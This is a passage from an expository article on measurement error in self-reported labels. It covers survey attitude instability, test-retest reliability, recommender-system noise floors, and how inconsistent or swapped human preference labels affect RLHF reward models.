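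A simple version of his account reproduces the figure of 13 in 20. Suppose 30 of 100 people hold a firm opinion and the other 70 choose at random between two answers each time. All 30 repeat their answer, and so do 35 of the 70 by chance, which makes 65 in 100, or 13 in 20. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used the same interviews, rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argued, among other things, that an attitude can vary over time without being absent or random.

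Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead estimated that error from vague questions and response options explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. Someone with a settled view on public housing may answer differently on two occasions if the question doesn't say how much housing the government would provide.

Achen's explanation can also produce the 13 in 20 figure. Suppose all 100 people hold a firm opinion, but a vague question leads each of them to choose the wrong side 23% of the time. A person's two answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%.

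Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a third explanation. Like Schwarz, they argued that people base each answer on whatever comes to mind, and they stressed that these thoughts often conflict. They tested this by asking people what they were thinking about as they answered, and interviewing them again about a month later.

On this account, people who consider more thoughts should give steadier answers. Suppose 80% of the thoughts a person might have about divorce favour making it easier. If she answers each time from one thought drawn at random, her two answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she draws three thoughts each time and goes with the majority, they will match 81% of the time.

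The best way for developers to improve their labels depends on which explanation is right. If Achen is right, a clearer question will produce better labels. If Converse is right, a clearer question won't improve the labels from people who have no opinion, and the developer should find out who they are. If Zaller and Feldman are right, each answer is a real but small sample of what the person thinks, so several answers would represent them better than one.

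*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, a recent paper from Harvard, tests whether respondents or questions are to blame when people's answers change. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate*, about 23% of answers changed when researchers repeated the question, and neither explanation accounted for this. The earliest documented study of this kind, in 1948, estimated that about 22% of answers changed when people were asked twice, a month apart, how they would vote.

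### What a third answer adds

Zaller and Feldman point out that researchers can't separate real change from random error with only two answers per person. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise showed how to do it with three. His method relies on the fact that real changes accumulate, while random errors are independent each time.

Let r12 be the correlation between people's first and second answers, and s12 the correlation between their true values on those two occasions. Random error makes the first correlation weaker than the second. If the question is equally reliable each time, and errors on different occasions are unrelated, the correlation shrinks in proportion to the reliability R:

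r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

The third line also requires that how people change after the second occasion doesn't depend on where they stood at the first. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels out the real change:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) had 118 people rate 100 films three times to separate random error from real changes in taste. The correlation was 0.8986 between the first and second ratings, 0.9028 between the second and third, and 0.8783 between the first and third. Reliability was therefore 0.8986 × 0.9028 / 0.8783 = 0.924, so about 8% of the variance was random error. Dividing 0.8783 by 0.924 gives 0.95, the correlation between people's true opinions at the start and at the end, so their tastes hardly changed.

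Ratings of two and three stars were the least stable, and those at the ends of the scale were steadier. People may remember films they loved or hated better than films they found mediocre. The ends also leave less room for error, since someone who thinks a film deserves five stars can only rate it too low.

The high reliability of 0.924 depends on how much the films and the people differ. If the list includes both classics and flops, and some people rate everything generously, much of the variance comes from large differences that small errors barely affect. The same people might be much less reliable at distinguishing between two films they like about equally.

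Memory can also distort the result. Suppose that without memory effects all three correlations would be 0.80, which gives a reliability of 0.80. If people partly remember their previous rating but not the one before that, r12 and r23 might rise to 0.85 while r13 stays at 0.80. The formula would then give a reliability of 0.85 × 0.85 / 0.80 ≈ 0.90.

The formula also can't settle the argument between Converse and Achen. In both versions of the 13-in-20 example, if the two sides are equally popular, every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.30, so the reliability is also 0.30. The share of people who give the same answer three times is 47.5% in both versions. The two versions differ only when people are asked a fourth time. About 39% would give the same answer all four times if 30% held firm opinions and the rest tossed coins, compared with 36% if everyone held an opinion and the question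 was vague.

### Rating the same trailer five times

The more often people answer the same question, the more likely they are to contradict themselves at least once. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), 67 people watched trailers for films and television shows and rated five of the trailers five times each, from one to five stars. The researchers mixed in other trailers to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. Depending on the trailer, between 50% and 90% of people gave it at least two different ratings.

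*Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 35% of people gave the same rating every time, about 50% used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. The first paper's introduction gives 27% for consistent ratings and 49% for three or more, so the exact split is uncertain.

These figures make the ratings look less reliable than they are. Someone who gives a trailer their usual rating 80% of the time has a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row (0.8⁵). If everyone were like this, about two-thirds of people would vary their rating at least once, even though 80% of all ratings would be the usual one.

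Asking the same question repeatedly also changes the answers. In another experiment by Jasberg and Sizov, 110 people rated photographs of European landmarks, and five of the photographs came up repeatedly. The average ratings shifted after the first round, then stayed stable until the fourth, so the first ratings seem to have been unusual, as first answers about anxiety often are. In the fifth round, individual ratings became more erratic, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

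This left only three usable ratings per person and photograph. The researchers' simulations suggest that each person would have to rate each item 1,000 to 2,000 times to determine precisely how much a recommender's measured error depends on this inconsistency. Developers can therefore estimate how reliable a rating question is across many people, but they can't measure precisely how consistent one person is about one trailer.

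### Diagnoses and a sense of purpose

People usually give steadier answers about facts than about feelings. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from a Stanford heart-health app that combines phone and watch data with questionnaires from 11,894 people. Some participants answered the same question more than once, so the researchers could check how often the answers matched. The table also gives kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

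| Question | People | Average gap in weeks | Same answer, % | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sex | 4,014 | 19.4 | 99.7 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes | 963 | 16.6 | 98.5 | 0.85 |
| Treatment for high blood pressure | 963 | 16.6 | 93.1 | 0.83 |
| Sleep disorder | 2,040 | 35.1 | 92.2 | 0.70 |
| Sense of purpose | 3,115 | 15.4 | 31.0 | Not reported |

The agreement percentages for rare conditions make the labels look more reliable than they are. Only 6.4% of the people in the diabetes prediction task reported having diabetes. If the share was similar among those who answered twice, about 88% of answers would match even if people's first and second answers were unrelated, because most people would say "no" both times.

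The sleep question asks whether a doctor or other health professional has ever told the person that they have a sleep disorder. A new diagnosis can turn a "no" into a "yes", but an accurate "yes" should never become a "no". In the prediction task, 15.7% of people said "yes". If the share was the same among people who answered twice, about 11.8% said "yes" both times and 7.8% said it only once. So about 40% of those who ever said "yes" also said "no" the other time. For a developer who wants to detect sleep disorders, this inconsistency is a much bigger problem than the 92.2% agreement rate suggests.

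The 31.0% for sense of purpose isn't comparable with the other figures. Schuetz and colleagues mark it as something that changes over time, and a question with many response options gives people more ways to differ. If people rated their sense of purpose from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points in their true values and 1 point in random error, reliability would be a respectable 0.8 or so, but only about 27% of people would choose the same number twice. To compare feelings with diagnoses fairly, researchers would need to know how far apart the two answers were, not just whether they matched.

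Schuetz and colleagues also compared people's reported conditions with the medicines they reported taking in a separate survey. For diabetes, the answers agreed for 97.9% of people, and for high blood pressure, 96.2%. But, as the researchers acknowledge, people can misreport consistently. For example, someone who hides a condition may also hide the medicine for it.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI answers and prompts

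Developers rarely ask people to judge the same AI answer twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether people's responses are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They looked for repeated ratings in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people rate AI replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The PluriHarms ratings are object labels, though they depend heavily on people's values.

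The researchers used a language model to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning an exact match. They compared pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's ratings for the two prompts were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

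Many of these pairs are not evidence of unstable preferences. In PRISM, people rated the replies, but the measure compared the prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. A person who gives a good reply 80 points and a bad reply to the same prompt 40 is doing what the developers want. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, it is 54.9%.

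The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the prompts in four of these differ in ways that matter. For example, one prompt asks how a school records pupils' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second as more harmful. In 106 cases across the four pairs, people rated the prompt that the researchers considered worse over 15 points higher than the other. An appendix classes these cases as consistent, but the headline inconsistency rate of 35.7% counts them as inconsistent. Counting them as consistent would lower the rate to 19.9%.

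### The same request in different words

The other three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. People's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases:

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | More than 30 points apart, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2 |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2 |
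| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

One person answered 100 to the first reactor prompt and 0 to the second. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people were responding to surface wording and forming their judgements as they answered.

The reactor prompts support this best, because changing the wording moved their average rating by 15 points. The average for the security prompts barely moved, so the large individual differences could be random error that would have occurred even if the wording had stayed the same. The researchers would have needed people to rate an identical prompt twice to find out. Ratings of the Goldman Sachs prompts seem very consistent, but most people considered those prompts harmless, and ratings close to 0 have little room to differ.

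The researchers also surveyed 15 people with two pairs of reworded prompts. Average ratings differed significantly for one pair but not the other. Two of the 15 participants gave ratings at least 15 points apart for the same request, but the sample is too small to estimate how common such gaps are.

### Sorting 44 contradictions

For the strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all identical. This left 44 cases, which they sorted by what they thought had gone wrong:

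| Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

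The 57% figure for non-attitudes covers only cases in which someone's ratings of the same reply differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't apply to PRISM ratings as a whole. The table leaves out everyone who rated the same reply consistently, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. Some people also contributed several cases. For instance, the three ratings of the reply to "Hello" form three inconsistent pairs.

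The categories depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly have a preference about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they saw no reason to prefer one rating over another. Since they assigned categories partly by type of content, some link between the two was bound to appear, yet they cite the strong link as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

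Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 might also have a stable opinion but use the scale differently each time. She might first give it 10 because it contains nothing useful, then 100 because it is a perfectly good reply to "Hello". The label would still be unreliable, but clearer instructions would probably help, as Achen's account predicts.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They measured inconsistency differently here. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random.

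People with below-median scores on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The researchers conclude that inconsistent people are more permissive, so their errors don't average out.

This measure does not require anyone to judge the same thing twice, and it can penalise careful raters. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 prompts designed to range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose one theme contains six prompts of increasing severity. One person rates them 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and another rates them all 100. The first person's ratings have a variance of about 1,167, and the second person's have a variance of zero. The first person therefore looks both inconsistent and permissive, though she may just have noticed that some prompts are worse than others.

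People who rate nearly everything in a theme at the top of the scale have little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for how widely they spread their ratings overall, but not for this lack of room. Someone who gives only top ratings in one theme still scores 0, even if he gives low ratings in other themes, because his ratings within that theme don't vary. The link between consistency and harsh ratings could therefore come largely from how the researchers measured consistency.

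The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce. In an appendix, the researchers describe simulations in which they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. If so, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters, which changed about one verdict in nine.

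Some verdicts would change no matter which raters the researchers removed. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and when half of all people consider a prompt harmful, the majority verdict of five people is equally likely to go either way. Comparing the result with the effect of removing a random half of the raters would show how much inconsistency itself matters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

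### Other ways to read the inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections, including that developers already have statistical models that allow for unreliable raters and difficult items. They reply that different problems need different treatment, because a response from someone with no preference contains nothing to learn, while a preference constructed on the spot still shows what the person considered important at that moment. They add that ordinary models of random error can't handle errors that lean towards leniency. The first reply is persuasive if developers can tell the two kinds of response apart, but the second depends on the doubtful measure of inconsistency.

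Another objection is that people answered inconsistently because they weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with the content. But someone can pass a check and still rate a greeting carelessly, perhaps because it seems unimportant. In the 44 cases, the researchers inferred inattention when someone gave a high rating to an obviously broken reply. They had no similar way to spot a careless rating of a good reply, so some of what they call non-attitudes may be inattention.

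The researchers also answer other objections that developers might raise. They argue that systematic errors do not average out over many ratings, and that repeating even a small number of items would help developers who are worried about the cost of checking for consistency. They also expect human feedback to remain important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, because safety training and personalisation still depend on human judgement. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or how much they affect the trained models.

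Consistency checks also fail to detect when raters understand a word like "helpful" differently, since each rater can repeat their earlier answers a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find such differences.

The small experiment described earlier tested preferences between AI answers more directly. People who repeated a comparison chose the same answer 68% of the time, which is consistent with both sides of the old debate. They could have had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and chosen at random in the rest, since 36% plus half of 64% is 68%. Or they could have had a stable preference every time and chosen against it 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is also 68%. Slight preferences seemed less stable than strong ones, but this could happen whether the people who reported them had weak preferences or none.

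## What errors in self-reports do to a trained model

Developers use self-reports both to train a model and to test it. Errors in the training labels can make the model worse, while errors in the test labels change only its score. Random error often lowers the score more than it harms the model, but systematic error can ruin a model without lowering its score.

### The highest correlation a perfect model can reach

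Suppose a model knew exactly how stressed everyone was. It still could not predict their answers perfectly, because each answer also contains random error. If Y = T + E and the error is unrelated to the true value, the correlation between true values and answers is

corr(T, Y) = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(Y)) = sd(T) / sd(Y) = √R

where sd is the standard deviation and R is the reliability. With a reliability of 0.70, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the answers at √0.70, or 0.84. Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, credit Hill and colleagues, who ran an early film recommender by email, with applying this limit to ratings.

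An imperfect model's score shrinks in the same proportion. If its predictions correlate at 0.60 with true stress, their correlation with the answers will be only 0.60 × 0.84 = 0.50. The developer may blame the sensors for a shortfall partly caused by errors in the labels.

Errors in the labels limit a model's measured accuracy, but a model can exceed that limit if its inputs contain the same errors. For example, a student in a bad mood may exaggerate both her stress and her tiredness. A model that predicts her stress answer from her tiredness answer then scores higher because it also predicts the exaggeration.

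### The noise floor

Recommender researchers usually measure a model's error in stars, using the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A perfect model would still miss each rating by that rating's random error, so its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the random error, σ. This minimum is the noise floor, which recommender researchers call the magic barrier.

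Developers can estimate the noise floor, σ, which is the typical size of the error in a single rating, from repeated ratings of the same item. If a person's opinion T stays the same and the errors E₁ and E₂ are independent, the two ratings are T + E₁ and T + E₂, and they differ by E₁ − E₂. The variances of independent errors add up even when one error is subtracted from the other, so the difference has a variance of 2σ² and a typical size of √2 × σ. In a study that asked 118 people to rate films three times, two ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.573 stars, which gives a noise floor of 0.573 / √2, or about 0.41 stars.

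Bellogín and colleagues define the floor as the whole difference, which would be 0.573. But an earlier rating is not a perfect prediction of a later one, because it has its own error. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) shows that, for RMSE, the best prediction is the average of the ratings the person would give over many occasions.

*Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) correctly derives the floor as the standard deviation of the error, but its estimation method gives too low a figure when there are only two ratings. The method uses each rating's distance from the average of the two. Ratings of 3 and 4 both lie 0.5 from their average of 3.5, so the estimate is 0.5 instead of 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71. Applied to the film study, the method would give 0.29.

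Even 0.41 is slightly too high, because some people really changed their minds about a film between ratings. The reliability calculated from all three ratings allows for such changes and suggests a floor of about 0.35.

Mistaking 0.573 for the floor could lead a developer to stop too early. When a model's own error is unrelated to the error in the labels, the squares add up:

measured RMSE² = model's error² + noise floor²

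With an error floor of 0.405 stars, a model with a measured error of 0.573 stars still misses people's true opinions by √(0.573² − 0.405²), or 0.41 stars. The floor also makes progress look slower than it is. By the same formula, if the developer reduces the model's own error by 20%, from 0.50 to 0.40 stars, the measured error falls by only 11%, from 0.64 to 0.57.

### How close recommenders come to the floor

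Jasberg and Sizov estimated a floor of about 0.73 stars from the experiment in which 67 people rated trailers five times. This figure covers only the 213 of 335 person-trailer pairs in which the rating varied. Counting the constant ratings as having no error would lower the floor to about 0.58 stars.

They also applied the inconsistency they had measured to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. They estimated the lowest achievable error at 0.669, compared with the winner's 0.857, and concluded that the error could still be cut by about 20%. This assumes that Netflix customers rated films as inconsistently as the people in the study rated trailers, which nobody has checked.

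Chance can decide which system looks best when systems score close to the floor. When Jasberg and Sizov tested three artificial recommenders on the repeated trailer ratings, the ranking depended on which round of ratings they used, and the perfect recommender sometimes came second. Chance matters less with a large test set. They estimated that the floor would vary by only about 0.0007 for the 2.8 million ratings in the Netflix test, though this is still larger than the 0.0001 precision of the contest's reported scores.

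The lowest error a recommender can reach also differs between people. In a study of 306 users of the film site Moviepilot, those whose ratings varied more within a genre or similar category also tended to be less consistent when they rated a film again. Bellogín and colleagues used this variation to divide all the site's users into two halves. The same recommender had an error of 20.1 points on a 100-point scale for the half whose ratings varied less, and 26.3 for the other half. Part of this gap would exist even if everyone rated consistently, since someone who gives every thriller 70 points is easy to predict. A developer who removed the users with less predictable ratings would therefore lower the error partly by removing people with more varied opinions.

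### Estimating wrong yes/no labels

In the heart-health app, 92.2% of people gave the same answer twice about whether they had ever received a diagnosis of a sleep disorder. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.922

which gives e = 0.041. About 4% of answers would be wrong, and a perfect model would score about 96%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a wrong "yes" is as likely as a wrong "no", and that nobody received a new diagnosis between the two answers.

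The assumption about the two kinds of error matters most to a developer. In the app's prediction task, 15.7% of people said "yes". The table shows two ways to produce both this figure and the 92.2% agreement, per 1,000 people:

| | Both errors equally likely | People only omit diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 121 | 157 |
| Wrong "yes" | 36 | 0 |
| Wrong "no" | 5 | 52 |

If people are as likely to falsely report a diagnosis as to omit one, 23% of the "yes" labels are wrong and nearly all the "no" labels are right. If people only omit diagnoses, all the errors are among the "no" labels. The agreement rate does not show which case is closer to the truth.

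Comparisons with medical records suggest that people often omit diagnoses. *Emergency department visits due to severe falls* compared patients' reports with those of their general practitioners. Patients reported 1 sleep disorder, 7 cases of depression and 32 of diabetes, while their doctors reported 19, 31 and 52. The records may also have gaps, since patients reported more eye diseases than their doctors did (38 against 23).

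Real change can look like error when questionnaires are years apart. Sheikh, Lund and Braaten (2016), in *Test–retest reliability of self-reported diabetes diagnosis*, compared questionnaires that Norwegian women completed in 1991, 1998 and 2005. A woman who developed diabetes in 1995 would correctly answer "no" in 1991 and "yes" in 1998.

Perfect agreement between repeated answers can reveal very little about their accuracy. In *Assessment of musculoskeletal symptoms and their impacts in the adolescent population*, every respondent said both times that elbow and knee symptoms had not kept them out of school. The formula would give an error rate of zero, but the data don't show whether someone who had missed school would have reported it.

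For preferences, the limit on a model's accuracy depends on why people contradict themselves. Two explanations fitted the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If people had stable preferences but sometimes chose against them, a perfect model could match 80% of their choices. If they had firm preferences in some comparisons and chose at random in the rest, no model could match more than 68%. A reward model that scores 68% might therefore be 12 percentage points below the limit or already at it.

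### What random error does to the model

A model can learn roughly the right average from training labels that contain random error. Suppose 1,000 students have the same sensor readings. Some overstate their stress and others understate it, but if the errors average zero, their average answer is still close to their average true stress. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict that average answer.

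Errors in self-reports increase the amount of data a developer needs. If the answers have a reliability of 0.70, their variance is 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times that of the true values, so estimating an average as precisely as with error-free answers takes 43% more answers. With too few answers, a flexible model may learn some of the errors as if they were real patterns.

Yes/no labels are different, because their errors can't average zero. A person who has a condition can only err towards "no", and a person who doesn't can only err towards "yes". Suppose 10% of people with certain sensor readings have a sleep disorder, and 4% of people answer wrongly, both among those who have it and among those who don't. The share who say "yes" will be 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.2%. If the true share is 90%, 86.8% will say "yes".

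More data would not change these figures. The model would still rank people correctly by risk, but it would overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. Chew and colleagues cite research by Cornelia Gruber and others, who similarly argue that training on labels with errors can bias a model systematically even when the errors are not systematic.

### When the test labels have the same bias

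Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, describe systematic error with a simple equation:

observed value = true value + αA

A is 1 where the bias is present and 0 where it is absent, and α is the size of the bias. The paper's main example is a database of disaster losses, where the recorded losses depend partly on how well each county collects data. If poorly staffed counties record too little damage, a model trained on the records will underestimate the damage there.

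Testing the model on more records from the same counties will not reveal the problem. The four television viewers from the first section watched 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours a day but left out the hour they watched on their phones, so ignoring random error, they would report 1, 2, 4 and 5 hours. A model that predicted their true viewing would appear to be wrong by an hour every time when tested on these reports, while a model that repeated their omission would appear to have no error, so the developer would choose the worse model.

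A larger dataset collected with the same questionnaire would make this choice look better supported. A test set collected with a different instrument could reveal a problem but would not show which instrument was right. Random errors can also hide smaller biases, as in the experiment with five versions of a tweet-labelling task, where models did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from the others.

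### Equal stress, different answers

Bias does more damage when it differs between groups. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same true level of what it measures give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in answers between groups may come from how they understand the question or use the scale.

Suppose two groups of 100 students are equally stressed. Group A's answers match their true stress. Students in group B take "stressed" to mean something closer to panic, so they answer one point lower. The developer labels answers of 5 or more as high stress.

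| True stress | Students in each group | Label in group A | Label in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | Low | Low |
| 4 | 30 | Low | Low |
| 5 | 30 | High | Low |
| 6 | 20 | High | High |

The labels show high stress for 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If sensors reveal each student's true stress and the model also receives the student's group as an input, it can reproduce every label and score 100% in both groups. But a university that used the model to offer help would find all 50 highly stressed students in group A and only 20 of the 50 in group B.

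A model that ignored the groups and flagged everyone with a true stress of 5 or more would find all 100 stressed students. But its accuracy against the labels would be 100% in group A and 70% in group B, where 30 of the 50 students it flagged would count as false positives. An audit that compared accuracy between groups would therefore favour the model that overlooks stressed students in group B. Chew and colleagues cite work by Laura Boeschoten and others showing that errors in the outcome can distort fairness assessments in this way.

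Leaving group membership out of the data may not help, because the model can often infer it from other details, such as language or location. The labels alone don't show whether group B is less stressed or just gives lower answers, so the developer can't fix the problem just by raising group B's answers by a point. Comparing answers to several questions can show that a group reads one of them differently, but it can't distinguish a tendency to give lower answers to every question from a real difference in stress.

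### Separating items, people and occasions

Researchers can separate some of these causes in object labels. Chew and colleagues write the error in a label as the sum of parts due to the item (β), the worker (ρ) and the occasion (σ):

error = β + ρ + σ

Here σ is the error itself, not the standard deviation as above. For subjective tasks, they add a term for each worker's interpretation of each item, which they do not count as error.

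They applied the model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four workers judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same workers judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

Chew and colleagues first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. The log-odds of an error varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between workers and 0.22 between occasions. An item one standard deviation harder than average therefore had about twice the usual odds of a wrong label, while a worker one standard deviation more error-prone than average raised the odds by about a third.

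Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a wrong label. This result is partly circular, because the researchers called an item ambiguous if workers had accepted more than one label for it. The figure for occasions is also doubtful, because nobody labelled the items twice. The researchers treated two ways of scoring the same label as two occasions.

The results changed when a label counted as wrong only if the worker later rejected their own explanation. Workers differed greatly (standard deviation 1.19), while items hardly differed at all (0.05). Workers were also less likely to reject their own explanations for ambiguous items. They seem to have had reasons they still accepted, even when others disagreed.

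In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues looked at who accepted whose explanations. Workers differed in how strictly they judged (1.08), and some pairs accepted each other's reasoning more than others did (0.48). The researchers conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single correct answer. But items also differed a lot (0.97), which better fits a mixture of individual interpretations and a single correct answer. Some of the agreement within pairs may also come from workers approving their own explanations, since the analysis counts each worker as a pair with themselves. With only four workers, the figures for differences between people are imprecise.

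The same analysis would not work for stress ratings. Researchers can use repeated answers to separate a student's usual level from changes between occasions, but they cannot use them to separate her real stress from her habits in using the scale.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Preference data record only which answer people chose, so a reward model has to infer the scores. Most do this with the formula from the delivery game, called the Bradley-Terry model after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, −ln(P), where P is the probability the formula gives to the answer people chose. If answer A's score is 2 points above answer B's, the model gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.13 if the label is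 A and 2.13 if it is B. A wrong label therefore has a strong effect on the scores when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

The formula treats all disagreement among raters as noise around one shared scale. If half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the model learns that both are equally good, although every rater prefers one to the other.

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and a fault swaps some of the recorded labels at random. The table shows the score difference a model would learn from plenty of data.

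| Labels swapped, % | Labels that favour A, % | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 82 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 74 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 66 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

When 20% of the labels are randomly swapped, the difference between the scores for A and B falls by more than half, but A still scores higher. Random swaps reduce the model's confidence long before they make it score the wrong answer higher.

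### Training on swapped labels

Wu found this pattern in real reward models. He swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. He then trained two language models of different sizes on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one, halved when he had swapped about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

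Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it lost 17.4 points and did no better than chance.

The Bradley-Terry model should learn a smaller margin from less reliable labels, although Wu presents the halved margin as a loss of signal that accuracy does not reflect. The smaller margin does not change which answer scores higher, but it can matter if the developer then trains a language model on the scores and weighs them against another penalty.

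How often the model's choices changed is a better sign of damage than its accuracy score. With 10% of labels swapped, the model chose differently from the one trained on the original labels on about 11% of test pairs. With 30% swapped, it did so on about 20%. Many of these changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy score, as some choices became right and others became wrong.

Wu left the test labels alone, so his accuracy figures measure harm to the model. A developer's faulty labelling tool would swap labels in the test set too. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy of about 66.5% would then appear to be about 63.2% (0.665 × 0.9 + 0.335 × 0.1). The errors in the test set would lower the score by 3.3 points, more than three times the model's real loss of accuracy.

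The original labels were also imperfect. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers who made the labels only about 63% of the time, and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. By the formula for repeated answers, 63% agreement between two equally fallible people would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time, though some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste. Wu made his swaps in labels that already contained these errors, so his results do not show how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate in total.

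### Errors on close pairs

People's real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since slight preferences are less stable than strong ones. Wu therefore also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. When he swapped the labels on the pairs with the largest margins, the smaller model differed from the original model on about 23% of test pairs. When he swapped those on the pairs with the smallest margins, it differed on about 40%, almost as many as when he swapped half of all labels at random.

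Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. That is plausible for correct labels, because a clear pair changes the model little once the model ranks it correctly. But the loss formula also implies that a wrong label on a clear pair should change the model more than a wrong label on a close pair. The result is therefore surprising, and the experiment does not establish its cause.

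Wu's experiment also exaggerates the errors unsure raters would make. Someone who can't decide between two answers picks the worse one about half the time, which adds random error. Wu instead reversed every close pair, giving the model a consistent pattern of wrong answers to learn. His result is a better guide to what happens when raters share a bias, such as choosing the longer answer whenever they are unsure.

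### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu also tested whether reward models trained on swapped labels could still pick good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing with that model raised the score by 0.335 over choosing at random. The benefit shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and was effectively zero when half were swapped.

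The test measures agreement with the original reward model, including any mistakes it had learned, because no people judged these answers. If the workers who labelled HH-RLHF shared a bias, an answer could score well by appealing to that bias.

Every damaged model, even the one trained on random labels, gave its top-ranked answer a higher score when there were more answers to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It follows from the procedure, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores measure. The scores from the model trained on random labels still tended to rise with an answer's length (a rank correlation of 0.39), so a developer who relied on them would mostly have been selecting longer answers.

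## Ways to collect and correct self-reported labels

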